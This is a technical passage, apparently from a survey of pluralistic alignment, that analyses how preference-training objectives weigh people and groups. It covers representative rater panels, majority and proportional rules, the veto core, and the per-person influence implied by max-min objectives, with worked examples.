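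The average-welfare version takes into account how much people care, which is why red wins in the table: it is everybody's first or second choice, while two people put blue last. But utility is hard to measure on a common scale. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) points out that doubling one person's rewards can change which policy has the highest total, even though that person's ranking of policies stays the same. If the three people who prefer blue had utilities of 2, 1 and 0, blue would have the higher average, at 1.2 against 1.0. Equal weights therefore give people an equal say only if the developer has first put their utilities on comparable scales.

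Gölz and colleagues calculate how much average welfare a developer can lose by relying on comparisons. They put utilities between 0 and 1 and use a number $b$ to represent how reliably people choose the response they like better. If each person supplies only one comparison, then for every training method there are populations in which the best policy achieves roughly $b/2$ times the average utility of the trained one. When $b$ is 5, a person who gets a utility of 1 from one response and 0 from another picks the better one 99 per cent of the time, and the factor is about 2.5. The worst case for Nash learning, which follows majorities, matches this limit. Standard preference training has a much weaker guarantee for average utility, because its worst-case factor grows exponentially in $b$ once the penalty for straying from the reference model takes effect.

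### Democratic Preference Optimization

In all three versions, the people who count should be the people the model is for. Raters are often volunteers or contractors, so giving every rater equal weight still favours the kinds of people who sign up. Sana and colleagues address this with Democratic Preference Optimization, which borrows from sortition, the selection of citizens' assemblies by lot. The procedure has three stages:

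1. **Set the quotas.** For each attribute, such as age or religion, the developer finds out how the target population divides and sets a minimum and maximum number of seats for every category. Sana and colleagues allowed 10 per cent either side of the proportional number. A category with a fifth of the population would therefore get between 27 and 31 seats on their panel of 145.
2. **Construct a lottery.** Many different panels usually satisfy the quotas. An algorithm called LEXIMIN assigns a probability to each panel so that the rater with the smallest chance of selection has as large a chance as possible. It then raises the second-smallest chance as far as it can, and so on.
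3. **Train the model.** The hard panel is a single panel drawn from the lottery, and the developer discards everybody else's comparisons. The soft panel keeps all the raters and weights each of them by their chance of selection.

For example, suppose half the population is religious, but a pool of ten raters contains only two religious people, and the quotas require two religious and two secular members on a panel of four. Both religious raters must serve every time. A lottery that always picked the same two secular raters would satisfy the quotas but leave the other six with no chance. LEXIMIN gives each secular rater a chance of 0.25. In the soft panel, the two religious raters have weights of 1 and the eight secular raters have weights of 0.25, so each group supplies half the total weight, matching its share of the population.

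Both schemes first average each rater's losses, so that people who judged many pairs do not count for more. If rater $i$ has a chance $q_i$ of selection, supplied $N_i$ comparisons and has a loss $\ell_{ij}$ on comparison $j$, the soft panel minimises

$$L_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i q_i \left(\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i} \ell_{ij}\right)$$

where $k$ is the number of seats. Sana and colleagues prove that this equals the hard-panel loss averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw.

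The method uses group labels only to represent individuals. In the example, a religious rater counts four times as much as a secular one because the religious rater represents more members of the public. Splitting a category doesn't change its total weight, since the quotas for the parts add up to the original quota. LEXIMIN's max-min rule concerns people's chances of taking part, whereas the max-min objective concerns how well the model serves them.

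The labels still matter, because the quotas cover one attribute at a time. A panel can have the right number of young people and the right number of religious people without including anybody who is both.

Sana and colleagues tested the method on PRISM with three of Meta's Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They set quotas for US adults on seven attributes: ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. For comparison, they trained one model on all the PRISM data, unweighted, and another on a subset that PRISM's creators had selected to represent the United States.

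The evaluation used a list of 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers five times per question. The score below is the average number of rival models, out of four, that a model beat. The results are for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Score |
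|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US subset | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| All PRISM data, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| None (base model) | – | – | 1.49 |

The order was the same at all three model sizes, and the soft panel's lead over unweighted data grew from 0.04 for the smallest to 0.08 for the largest. Sana and colleagues conclude that representative feedback brings a model closer to the values of a representative public.

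The evidence for this is weaker than the hard panel's score makes it appear. The hard and soft panels have the same loss on average and are meant to represent the same population, so representativeness cannot explain why the hard panel did so much better. Something else must have helped, perhaps the luck of a single draw or the repetition of a small dataset. All the models trained for the same number of steps, which meant about two passes through the full data but about twenty through the hard panel's. Sana and colleagues retrained the hard-panel model with fewer steps and got the same ranking of models, but the retrained model still made about twelve passes through its data.

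The comparison between the soft panel and the unweighted data is cleaner, since both used the same set of comparisons. The soft-panel model won 52 per cent of the time (confidence interval 50.6 to 53.4 per cent), but this small gain combines the effect of representative weights with that of dividing by each rater's number of comparisons. The panel also represented the United States only loosely, since 56 of its 145 members came from the US part of the study and 27 from the British part. The test measures how well a model follows principles that a public endorsed collectively, so it does not show whether any minority was better served.

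### How equal votes can leave a minority with nothing

The main objection to equal standing for individuals is that a perfectly representative panel can still produce a model that ignores a minority. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a near tie, in which 501 people prefer one response and 499 prefer another. A model trained simply to maximise the learned reward always gives the first response, and so does a model trained with Nash learning. If two people change their minds, both models always give the second response instead. However small the majority, the model never gives the response that the minority prefers, even when that minority is nearly half the population.

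In practice, the penalty for straying from the reference model softens near ties. If the reference model gives both responses equally often and a fraction $p$ of people choose the first, the odds of the first response in the best policy are

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At $\beta$ = 0.1, the model gives the response the 501 people prefer about 51 per cent of the time, which is close to proportional. But with a majority of 60 per cent, it gives the majority's response 98 per cent of the time. The objection is therefore more serious for clear majorities than for near ties.

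Weighting people equally can also give a minority less than its fair share of influence when developers average people's values directly. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) analyses a proposal based on the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The proposal represents each person's values by a vector $\theta$, which contains a weight for every feature of an outcome, such as the number or age of the victims. The car picks the outcome that scores highest under the population's average vector.

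Feffer and colleagues assume that everyone within a group has the same values. If a minority with population share $s$ has the vector $\theta_D$ and the majority has $\theta_A$, both of length one, the average points in the direction of

$$s\,\theta_D + (1-s)\,\theta_A$$

The important measure is how often the minority gets its way when the groups disagree. Under proportionality, a minority with 10 per cent of the population would win 10 per cent of these disputes. In the model, when the groups' vectors are 30 degrees apart, the groups disagree about one case in six, and the minority wins 9.7 per cent of the disputes. At 90 degrees they disagree about half the cases, and the minority wins 7.0 per cent. At 150 degrees they disagree about five cases in six, and the minority wins 2.3 per cent. The minority therefore falls furthest short of its share when the groups disagree most often and it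 has the most at stake.

The outcome gets worse if people misreport their values. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can adjust its own report to bring the average back to its true values. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever the game has a stable outcome in which neither side randomizes. For a 10 per cent minority, such an outcome exists unless the two groups' vectors point in almost exactly opposite directions. Taking the median of each feature's weight instead of the average removes the incentive to misreport, but in their two-group setting the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest.

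These results do not transfer exactly to language models, because training combines raters' comparisons and raters don't report vectors. But they show that weighting inputs equally does not guarantee proportional outcomes. A majoritarian could reply that losing a fair vote is not unjust, though this defence is weak when the same minority keeps losing.

### Giving each person a share of the outcome

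Supporters of the proportional version respond by giving each person an equal share of the decisions instead of an equal vote on every one. The simplest rule of this kind is random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and follows that person's first choice. A minority with 10 per cent of the population wins 10 per cent of the disputes. Nobody has a reason to misreport their preferences, because a report matters only when it decides the outcome. The rule requires no group labels, and a group's influence is the sum of its members' influence.

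Feffer and colleagues list several objections from the economics literature, including that the rule leaves too much to chance, ignores everyone except the person selected, and seems unsuitable for major decisions. These objections carry less weight for a chatbot that answers similar questions millions of times, because each view then gets a stable share of the answers.

More troubling, a proportional outcome does little for each member of a small group. If the chatbot gives the religious reply one time in ten, a religious user still gets the secular reply nine times in ten. With the utilities from the earlier example, the minority's average rises only from 0.10 to 0.15, while the majority's falls from 0.90 to 0.83. Average utility across persons falls from 0.82 to 0.76, a much smaller loss than under the max-min policy, which brought everyone to 0.43.

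Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, show how to make a series of decisions proportional without relying on chance. If the members of a group with, say, 10 per cent of the voters can agree on an option every time, the group must get a corresponding share of the decisions. In the strongest form of this requirement, at least one member must approve of 10 per cent of the decisions. The guarantee covers every possible group, so nobody has to define the groups in advance.

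One of their voting rules, the Method of Equal Shares, gives each voter a budget of one unit. The price of a decision is the number of voters divided by the number of decisions, and the supporters of the winning option share it. In the earlier example, 100 people faced 50 questions, with the same 10 people in the minority every time. Each decision costs 2 units, so the majority can afford 45 decisions and the minority 5. The number of satisfied preferences falls from 4,500 to 4,100, but the 10 people no longer lose on every question.

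Chandak and colleagues also applied such rules to the Moral Machine data. They trained a separate model on the answers from each of 197 countries and let the models vote on new dilemmas. This produced much more equal outcomes than a single model trained on everybody's answers, except when the countries already agreed closely. But each country had one vote regardless of its population, so the experiment tested proportionality between countries, not between people.

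Their study of ballots from US elections comes closer to the individual case, since the voters were real people. Proportional approval voting, another of their rules, spread satisfaction more evenly than choosing the most popular option on each issue, and average satisfaction was almost as high.

### Estimating shares without group labels

Random dictatorship requires knowing people's first choices, but preference data usually consists of comparisons between two responses. Kim and colleagues prove that pooled comparisons do not contain enough information to determine first choices. Suppose there are three responses, A, B and C. In one population, a third of people rank them ABC, a third BAC, and a third CAB. In another, two thirds rank them ABC and a third CBA. In both populations, two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer A to C, and two thirds prefer B to C. Yet B is the first choice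 of a third of the first population and of nobody in the second.

Since exact proportionality is out of reach, Kim and colleagues formulate two weaker requirements. Let $s_k$ be the share of people whose first choice is response $y_k$. Population-proportional alignment requires the model to give every response at least some positive fraction $c$ of its share:

$$\frac{\pi(y_k)}{s_k} \ge c$$

A value of $c$ = 1 means exact proportionality. The value may differ between populations but must always be above zero.

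The second requirement, population-bounded manipulability, limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. If $\pi'$ is the policy after the group with share $s_k$ has misreported, then

$$\pi'(y_k) \le \gamma_1 s_k + \gamma_2, \qquad \gamma_1 > 0,\quad \gamma_1+\gamma_2 = 1$$

Therefore, only a group that makes up the whole population can make the model always give its favourite response. Random dictatorship satisfies both requirements in their strictest form, while standard preference training and Nash learning satisfy neither.

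The algorithm that Kim and colleagues propose rests on a simple observation. Everybody whose first choice is A prefers A to every other response, so the share of such people cannot exceed the support for A in its worst head-to-head comparison. This gives an upper limit $u_k$ for each response. The model then gives each response in proportion to its limit:

$$\pi(y_k) = \frac{u_k}{\sum_j u_j}$$

In the example, the limits are 2/3 for A and 1/3 each for B and C, so the model gives A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. Every response gets at least three quarters of its true share, whichever of the two populations the comparisons came from. In general, the guaranteed fraction is one divided by the sum of the limits, and a developer can calculate it from the data. With only two responses, the limits add to one and the outcome is exactly proportional.

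This last result assumes that people always choose the response they rank higher. If they sometimes choose the other one, these random errors tend to favour the smaller side. In the chatbot example, the pooled data with such errors showed 86 per cent support for the secular reply, so the algorithm would give the religious reply 14 per cent of the time, more than the group's 10 per cent share.

The guarantees weaken as the number of responses grows. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on pooled comparisons can guarantee more than $2/M$ of a proportional share in every population, where $M$ is the number of responses. With 20 responses, that is a tenth of a proportional share. The limit on manipulation is also loose. For a group with share $s_k$, their bound for the algorithm is $(1+s_k)/2$, which would allow a group with a 10 per cent share to get its favourite response up to 55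 per cent of the time. A tighter bound applies when the group's response does badly in some comparison.

The test of the algorithm used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Quality was measured by the win rate, which is how often people would prefer the recommended film to one picked at random. Proportionality was measured by the fraction of its proportional share that the worst-treated film received. Standard preference training had a win rate of 78 per cent and a proportionality of zero, compared with 60 per cent and 0.49 for the new algorithm. An adjustable setting lets the developer move between these extremes by favouring responses with high limits. The conflict between win rate and proportionality is unavoidable, because a rule that always picks the majority's favourite cannot also give the minority a share.

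The results for language models were less clear. Kim and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on simulated opinions about ten colours. Here they measured the win rate against the model before training.

| Data | Method | Win rate | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Proportional algorithm | 62% | 0.09 |
| Colours | Direct preference optimization | 86% | 0.00 |
| Instructions, by expertise | Proportional algorithm | 76% | 0.14 |
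| Instructions, by expertise | Direct preference optimization | 77% | 0.13 |
| Instructions, by style | Proportional algorithm | 84% | 0.50 |
| Instructions, by style | Direct preference optimization | 85% | 0.38 |

The colour model gave at least one colour only 9 per cent of its proportional share, and its win rate fell sharply. The other rows come from a dataset of 52,000 ordinary instructions, for which GPT-4.1 simulated groups that wanted different levels of expertise or different styles. The algorithm improved proportionality among the style groups but made almost no difference among the expertise groups. GPT-4.1 also judged which group each response suited, and Kim and colleagues suspect that its errors obscured the effect.

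Another limitation is that proportionality, as they define it, considers only first choices. Suppose the chatbot could also ask grieving users what would help. This reply gives the majority a utility of 0.8 and the minority 0.5, so both groups like it nearly as much as their first choice. Random dictatorship would never use it, and the algorithm would use it about 9 per cent of the time. Yet compared with random dictatorship, always asking would raise the minority's utility from 0.15 to 0.50 and lower the majority's only from 0.83 to 0.80.

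### Blocking power that grows with size

A different approach is to let people rule out what they like least. The proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced and Alamdari and colleagues adapt to policies, lets a coalition veto a share of the alternatives equal to its share of the people. A coalition with 10 per cent of the people can block a policy if all its members prefer at least 90 per cent of the possible policies to it, while for a coalition with 60 per cent the threshold is at least 40 per cent. The core consists of the policies that no coalition can block. Any set of people can form a coalition, so the rule again needs no group labels.

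In the chatbot example with two replies, a policy is the fraction of replies that are secular, from 0 to 1. The religious 10 per cent can block any fraction above 0.9, because they prefer all the lower ones, and the secular 90 per cent can likewise block any fraction below 0.9. Apart from a tiny margin in the formal definition, this leaves only the policy that gives the secular reply nine times in ten, so the veto core gives the same result as random dictatorship.

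The veto core and random dictatorship give different results when the chatbot can also ask what would help. The core then excludes the random-dictatorship policy, because there is another policy that everybody prefers. It contains only mixtures of the secular reply and the question, with the question making up between about 35 and 84 per cent of the answers. Across these mixtures, the majority's utility is between 0.82 and 0.86 and the minority's is between 0.24 and 0.43. The veto core can therefore include compromises that a rule based on first choices leaves out.

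Alamdari and colleagues give a procedure for finding a policy in the core. Each of the $n$ people in turn removes their least favorite remaining policies, about $1/n$ of the original set. The developer then picks the remaining policy with the highest total reward. The vetoes depend only on how each person ranks the policies, so they don't require comparing different people's utilities, but the final choice does.

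The procedure requires a complete reward function for every person, which a few dozen comparisons per rater can hardly provide. Alamdari and colleagues did not include the veto core in their experiments, which were about warehouse monitoring, not language models.

The rule also depends on how the developer counts alternatives. Suppose the chatbot can choose between the religious reply and two wordings of the secular reply that everybody finds equally good. A randomly chosen mixture of the three contains fewer religious replies on average than a mixture of two, so some policies with few religious replies no longer rank among the minority's worst 10 per cent. The policies left in the core give the religious reply about 5 per cent of the time instead of 10. A language model can word the same reply in countless ways, so a developer would have to decide which wordings count as separate alternatives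 before the veto could protect anybody.

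## How much extra influence members of small groups get

Under equal group weighting, a member of a small group has more influence than a member of a large one by exactly the ratio of the group sizes. The corresponding ratio under the max-min objective is not obvious, because the formula contains a minimum and no weights. Anyone who objects that max-min gives members of small groups too much influence must first work out the weights it implies, which depend on each group's size and how much the group has at stake.

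A stripped-down version of the chatbot example keeps the arithmetic simple. A shared policy gives answer A with probability $q$ and answer B otherwise. Ninety per cent of people get a utility of 1 from A and 0 from B, so each of them gets $q$ on average. The other 10 per cent want B and get $1-q$. With equal person weighting, average utility is

$$0.9\,q + 0.1\,(1-q) = 0.1 + 0.8\,q$$

so the best policy always gives A. The average is then 0.9, and the small group gets nothing. The max-min policy makes the smaller of $q$ and $1-q$ as large as possible, which means $q$ = 0.5 and a utility of 0.5 for everybody.

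Fixed equal group weights produce neither result. The average over the two groups is $0.5q + 0.5(1-q)$, which equals 0.5 for every $q$, so this rule gives the developer no reason to choose one policy over another. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) is therefore right to list population weighting, equal weighting and max-min welfare as separate rules with different normative priorities.

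### Writing the minimum as a weighted average

The game behind group robust preference optimization has a counterpart for utilities. An adversary looks at the policy and then sets the group weights to make the weighted average utility as low as possible, so the max-min problem becomes

$$\max_\pi\; \min_w\; \sum_g w_g\, U_g(\pi)$$

where the weights $w_g$ sum to one.

In the reverse order, the adversary sets the weights first and the developer then picks the best policy for them. Moving second never hurts the developer, but by the minimax theorem, the order makes no difference if the payoff is linear in both the policy and the weights. *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* (2024) proves this for a language model whose adversary chooses the prompts, and a weighted average of utilities has the same form. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*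 (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) shows that the order still makes no difference when the developer adds the penalty for straying from the reference model. The groups in that paper are objectives such as helpfulness and safety, but the mathematics is the same for groups of people.

Let $V$ be the value that both orders give, $\pi^*$ the max-min policy and $w^*$ the adversary's best weights when moving first. Then

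$$V = \min_g U_g(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_g w^*_g\, U_g(\pi^*) \;\le\; \max_\pi \sum_g w^*_g\, U_g(\pi) = V$$

The chain begins and ends with the same number, so both inequalities must be equalities. The right-hand equality means that the max-min policy also maximises the weighted average at the weights $w^*$. These are the equilibrium weights, which means that neither the developer nor the adversary could do better by changing their choice alone. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) proves more generally that max-min strategies and equilibrium strategies are the same in any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss.

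In the example, let $w$ be the small group's weight. The weighted average is $(1-w)q + w(1-q)$. If $w$ is below 0.5, the developer's best reply is $q$ = 1, which is worth $1-w$. If $w$ is above 0.5, the best reply is $q$ = 0, which is worth $w$. The adversary wants the developer's best reply to be worth as little as possible, so it chooses $w$ = 0.5.

Dividing these weights by the population shares gives a per-person influence of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 for members of the small group and 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 for members of the large one, a ratio of 9. With only two answers and no penalty, the same ratio would also justify any other mixture, such as $q$ = 0.9. The ratio describes how much a unit of utility counts for different people, not how often each group gets its answer.

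The equality on the left of the chain holds only if all the weight is on groups at the minimum, so any group that is better served than the worst-off has no weight. Suppose that 30 of the 90 per cent prefer A only mildly, with a utility of 0.8 from A and 0.6 from B. The max-min policy is still $q$ = 0.5, which gives them 0.7. They therefore have no influence, and the policy would be the same if they preferred B just as mildly.

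The penalty for straying from the reference model also changes the weights. Son and colleagues prove that, with the penalty, each set of weights has only one best policy. This is the usual solution of the penalised objective, with the weighted average of the groups' rewards as the reward. If the reference model in the example already gives A 90 per cent of the time and $\beta$ is 0.1, the max-min policy is still $q$ = 0.5. But the small group now needs a weight of 0.61 to move the model that far from the reference, and the influence ratio rises to 14.

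### Why lower stakes bring more influence

Suppose the members of the small group care half as much about the answer. They get 0.5 from B and 0 from A, so their average utility is $0.5(1-q)$. The max-min policy makes the two groups' utilities equal:

$$q = 0.5\,(1-q) \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

The small group now gets its preferred answer two times in three instead of half the time, although its members care less about it. The equilibrium weights are 1/3 for the large group and 2/3 for the small one, because only these make the weighted average the same for every $q$. The per-person influence is 0.37 in the large group and 6.67 in the small one, so each member of the small group has 18 times as much influence as each member of the large group.

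| Aim | Small group's stakes | $q$ | Large group's utility | Small group's utility | Average across persons | Influence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal person weighting | Full | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Max-min | Full | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9 |
| Equal person weighting | Half | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Max-min | Half | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 18 |

Each additional B answer now raises the small group's utility by only half as much, so the group needs more B answers to draw level with the others. For the same reason, if the developer gives B slightly more often, each member of the large group loses twice as much utility as each member of the small group gains. A weighted average can therefore favour stopping at $q$ = 1/3 only if each unit of the small group's utility has twice the weight of each unit of the large group's.

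More generally, let $d_g$ be the difference between what a member of group $g$ gets from the preferred answer and from the other one, and let $s_g$ be the group's population share. With two answers, two groups that want different ones and no penalty, the influence ratio is

$$\frac{w_{\text{small}}/s_{\text{small}}}{w_{\text{large}}/s_{\text{large}}} = \frac{s_{\text{large}}\; d_{\text{large}}}{s_{\text{small}}\; d_{\text{small}}}$$

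provided that neither group is the worst-off whatever the policy. The right-hand side compares what the two groups have at stake in total. The original chatbot example, with differences of 0.7 and 0.5, gives a ratio of 12.6. If each member of the small group had nine times as much at stake as each member of the large group, the ratio would be 1, and max-min would be compatible with equal influence.

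The more strongly total welfare favours the large group's answer, the more influence max-min gives each member of the small group. One defence of this is to refuse to add up benefits across people, but that defence is weaker when the small group has little at stake. When $q$ moves from 1 to 1/3, each member of the large group loses 0.67 and each member of the small group gains only 0.33.

However, reducing a group's stakes does not always mean it gets its preferred answer more often. In the calculation above, the small group's members lost half the benefit of the answer they wanted. Suppose instead that they became more tolerant of the other answer, with a utility of 0.5 from A and 1 from B. The two groups' utilities are then equal at $q$ = 2/3, so the small group gets its preferred answer only a third of the time. The weights are still 1/3 and 2/3 and the ratio is still 18, because these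 depend only on the difference in utility between the two answers. The small group's utilities in the two cases differ only by a constant, so a developer cannot tell from comparisons which of the two policies is the max-min policy.

### The scale of rewards

Everything so far has assumed that the utilities of different groups are on a common scale, but learned rewards are not. *MixDPO* (2026), which proposes a training method that allows for differences in preference strength, points out that alignment datasets do not record this strength directly. A reward model trained on comparisons learns how consistently people choose. If the large group picks A 95 per cent of the time, the gap between its rewards for A and B is about 2.9. If the small group picks B 81 per cent of the time, its gap is about 1.45. The developer will conclude that the small group has half as much at stake, and max-min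 training will double its members' relative influence. Those members may care less, or they may have judged more hastily or found the responses harder to tell apart.

Mukherjee and colleagues state a lemma that connects weak preferences with protection. According to the lemma, the worst-served group is the one whose ideal policy spreads its answers most evenly, as happens when a group's rewards are close together. This cannot be true for every choice of constants, because adding a constant to one group's rewards can change which group is worst served without changing any group's ideal policy. In both versions of the half-stakes example, though, the small group does have the more even ideal policy and receives the larger weight.

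Low rewards reduce a group's influence under a fixed weighted average but increase it under a minimum. If a developer gives each group a weight of 0.5 in the average, all values of $q$ are equally good, but halving the small group's rewards makes $q$ = 1 the best policy. An error in the scale of a group's rewards can therefore help or harm that group, depending on the objective.

The obvious remedy is to normalise the rewards. *The Danger Of Arrogance* (2024), which studies learning in two-player games, notes that the worst-off player's reward is not a stable criterion, because shifting or stretching one player's rewards changes it. It proposes subtracting a baseline from each player's reward and dividing the result by a quantity in the same units. In one experiment, Son and colleagues rescaled every reward by its mean and standard deviation so that differences in scale would not affect the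 results. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) evaluates each response relative to the rewards of its preference group, and presents this as a way to stop training from suppressing minority preferences.

Normalisation sets the scale by convention. If the developer rescales each group's utilities to run from 0 for the worse answer to 1 for the better one, all versions of the example return to $q$ = 0.5. That is a good result if the difference in scale was an artefact. But if the small group really has half as much at stake, the rescaling hides a relevant fact, and a unit of its members' actual welfare still counts 18 times as much as a unit of anyone else's.

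The max-min policy also depends on the baseline from which rewards are measured. Suppose the reference model gives A 90 per cent of the time, and the developer measures each group's reward relative to its average under that model. Both groups then start at zero, and any change that helps one pushes the other below zero. The max-min policy is therefore to leave the model at $q$ = 0.9, so whatever imbalance existed before training becomes the standard of equal treatment. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* uses a similar convention, adding the same constant to every party's reward. It notes that other constants may lead to a different welfare-maximising policy, and makes its guarantees conditional on the one it has fixed.

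### The same effect in group robust preference optimization

Group robust preference optimization compares losses instead of rewards, but it also gives more weight to groups with weak preferences. Each comparison from group $g$ affects the policy in proportion to $\alpha_g / N_g$, the group's weight divided by its number of comparisons. If the large group supplied 900 comparisons and the small group 100, and the two groups had equal weights, each comparison from the small group would have nine times the influence of one from the large group.

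| Small group's weight | Weight per comparison, large group | Weight per comparison, small group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (as in pooled training) | 0.00100 | 0.00100 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.00056 | 0.00500 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 0.00022 | 0.00800 | 36 |

If the raters mirror the population and each judges the same number of pairs, these are also the ratios of influence per person.

The weight can move away from 0.5, because the algorithm keeps raising the weight of the group with the higher loss. Under a shared policy, where it settles depends on how consistently each group chooses. Let $p$ be the preference for A that the trained model implies. Two groups with different preferences have the same loss only when $p$ = 0.5, and training reaches this value when the weighted average of the groups' preferences for A is 0.5. If both groups pick their favoured answer 95 per cent of the time, equal weights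 achieve this. If the small group picks B only 61 per cent of the time, its weight has to rise to 0.8, since 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.39 is about 0.5. The group with the weaker preference then has four times the weight of the other, and each of its comparisons counts 36 times as much. The result is the same whether its members are individually unsure or disagree with one another.

Simulations by Ramesh and colleagues are consistent with this account. When two groups differed only in how much data they supplied, the robust method did only slightly better than fixed weights that cancelled the difference in size. Its advantage was much larger when the groups' responses also differed in ways that made one group harder to learn from.

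Collecting more data from a small group does not change the group's total weight. If the developer recruits raters until the small group supplies 500 of 1,000 comparisons, equal group weights give every comparison the same weight. But the group still makes up 10 per cent of the population the model serves, so each of its members still has nine times the influence of a member of the large group.

More data can nevertheless make a group's weight more useful, because the weight applies to a training objective that contains estimates of what people want. Mukherjee and colleagues used MaxMin-RLHF to train models to write film reviews for a simulated majority and minority, then scored the reviews by the minority's own standard. A max-min policy trained with the true rewards scored 0.81. MaxMin-RLHF scored 0.67 when the minority supplied 20 per cent of the data and 0.59 when it supplied 1 per cent.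 At equal group weights, each member of a 1 per cent minority would have 99 times as much influence as each majority member, yet the minority in this test was served worse at 1 per cent than at 20 per cent. The ratio is best understood as the formal influence that an objective grants, which can exceed the benefit people receive.

### Where the indifference to numbers comes from

A ratio of 9 or 18 can arise without dividing people into groups. Suppose 90 of 100 people get $q$, the other 10 get $1-q$, and we maximise the utility of the worst-off person. The lowest of the 100 utilities is still the smaller of $q$ and $1-q$, so the policy is still $q$ = 0.5. The adversary now assigns weights to individuals and must place half the total on each side. If each half is spread evenly, each person who wants A gets a weight of 0.5 / 90 = 0.0056 and each person who wants B gets 0.5 / 10 = 0.05, which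 is again a ratio of 9.

Max-min over groups and max-min over individuals give the same result whenever a model serves all members of each group equally well. Max-min therefore disregards how many people are affected because it uses only the minimum, and applying it to individuals instead of groups does not change this.

Critics who want numbers to count therefore have to reject the minimum itself, not just its application to groups. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025), a study in welfare economics, includes a condition called replication invariance, which requires the ranking of two outcomes to stay the same if every person is replaced by the same number of copies. Both the average and the minimum meet this condition, so turning 90 and 10 people into 900 and 100 changes neither ranking. If only A's side grows, equal person weighting becomes more favourable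 to A, while max-min does not change.

The study also discusses the economists Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden's principle of non-aggregation, which says that one badly-off person should not have to make a great sacrifice so that many well-off people can each gain very little. Many people who reject max-min could accept this principle, which requires a small sacrifice from the best-off person only when the worst-off person gains a sufficiently large benefit in return. The example does not meet that condition. When $q$ moves from 1 to 0.5 with full stakes, each member of the large group loses as much as each member of the small group gains, and with half stakes each loses twice as much as each member of the small group gains. Justifying the max-min policy therefore requires a stronger premise than non-aggregation.

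Grouping does make a difference when members of a group fare differently. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024), a paper on fairness in automated decisions, gives an example with six people who earn 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 euros an hour. In one distribution, members of two groups alternate down the list. In the other, the three lowest earners all belong to a marginalised group. The two distributions are equally good if judged by the worst-off person, who earns 10 euros in both. If they are judged by the average of the worst-off group, the first is better, because that average is 30 euros instead of 20.

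The paper applies max-min to individuals, using the worst-off 5 per cent so that a single outlier cannot decide the result. It separately checks whether one group is over-represented at the bottom. It treats such a concentration as evidence of structural injustice, but not as a replacement for the question of how badly off each person is. MaxMin-RLHF combines the two questions in one number. The objection that it puts categories before people is therefore stronger the more mixed its groups are.

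### When the large group is worse served

The max-min objective does not favor small groups as such. If the large group's stakes are halved instead of the small group's, the utilities are $0.5q$ and $1-q$. The max-min policy becomes $q$ = 2/3, and the large group's weight rises to 2/3. Each member of the small group still has 4.5 times as much influence as each member of the large one, half the ratio with equal stakes.

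The ratio can also fall below one. Suppose the model writes poorly in the large group's language, so that members of the large group get only 0.4 from A and nothing from B, while members of the small group get 0.5 from A and 1 from B. The large group is worse off under every policy, so the adversary gives it all the weight and the model always gives A, as it would under equal person weighting. Members of the large group have an influence of 1.11 and members of the small group have none. An advocate of equal influence could still object that members of the small group have too little.

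Something similar may have happened in the five-country experiment of Ramesh and colleagues, where the weights of the two groups with the lowest initial accuracy rose during training. These groups are Egypt and Japan if the groups are numbered in the order in which the countries are listed. Japan had the most data of the five, with 712 items against 309 for China, so the extra weight did not simply go to the groups with the least data. But Egypt and Japan have the smallest populations of the five, so their people already had the most influence per person under equal group weighting, and raising their weights gave them still more.

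## Compromises between the two

With the 90/10 split, equal person weighting always gives answer A ($q$ = 1), and the max-min objective gives it half the time ($q$ = 0.5). A developer who finds the first too harsh on the small group and the second too harsh on everyone else can look for a rule in between. The developer then has to decide whether to count persons or groups, and how much priority to give whoever is worse off. Most published compromises focus on priority, but in this example the choice between counting persons and counting groups often makes more difference.

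### Mixing the average with the worst-served group

Ramesh and colleagues concede that their robust objective may be too conservative and could lower average performance. In an appendix, they propose minimising a mixture of the two aims:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g\, L_g(\pi) \;+\; \chi\, \max_g L_g(\pi)$$

Here $\chi$ is the worst-served group's share of the mixture, and the $\mu_g$ are fixed weights that the developer chooses. If these equal the population shares, the first part counts persons equally. The counterpart for utilities in the example is to maximise

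$$(1-\chi)(0.1+0.8\,q) \;+\; \chi\,\min(q,\,1-q)$$

Above $q$ = 0.5, every increase of 0.1 in $q$ raises the average by 0.08 and lowers the minimum by 0.1. The gain in the average outweighs the loss in the minimum only when $\chi$ is below 4/9, so the outcome jumps from $q$ = 1 to $q$ = 0.5 at that point. No value of $\chi$ singles out a policy in between, because the small group's total weight, $0.1 + 0.9\chi$ while it is worse served, has no effect on the outcome until it reaches a half.

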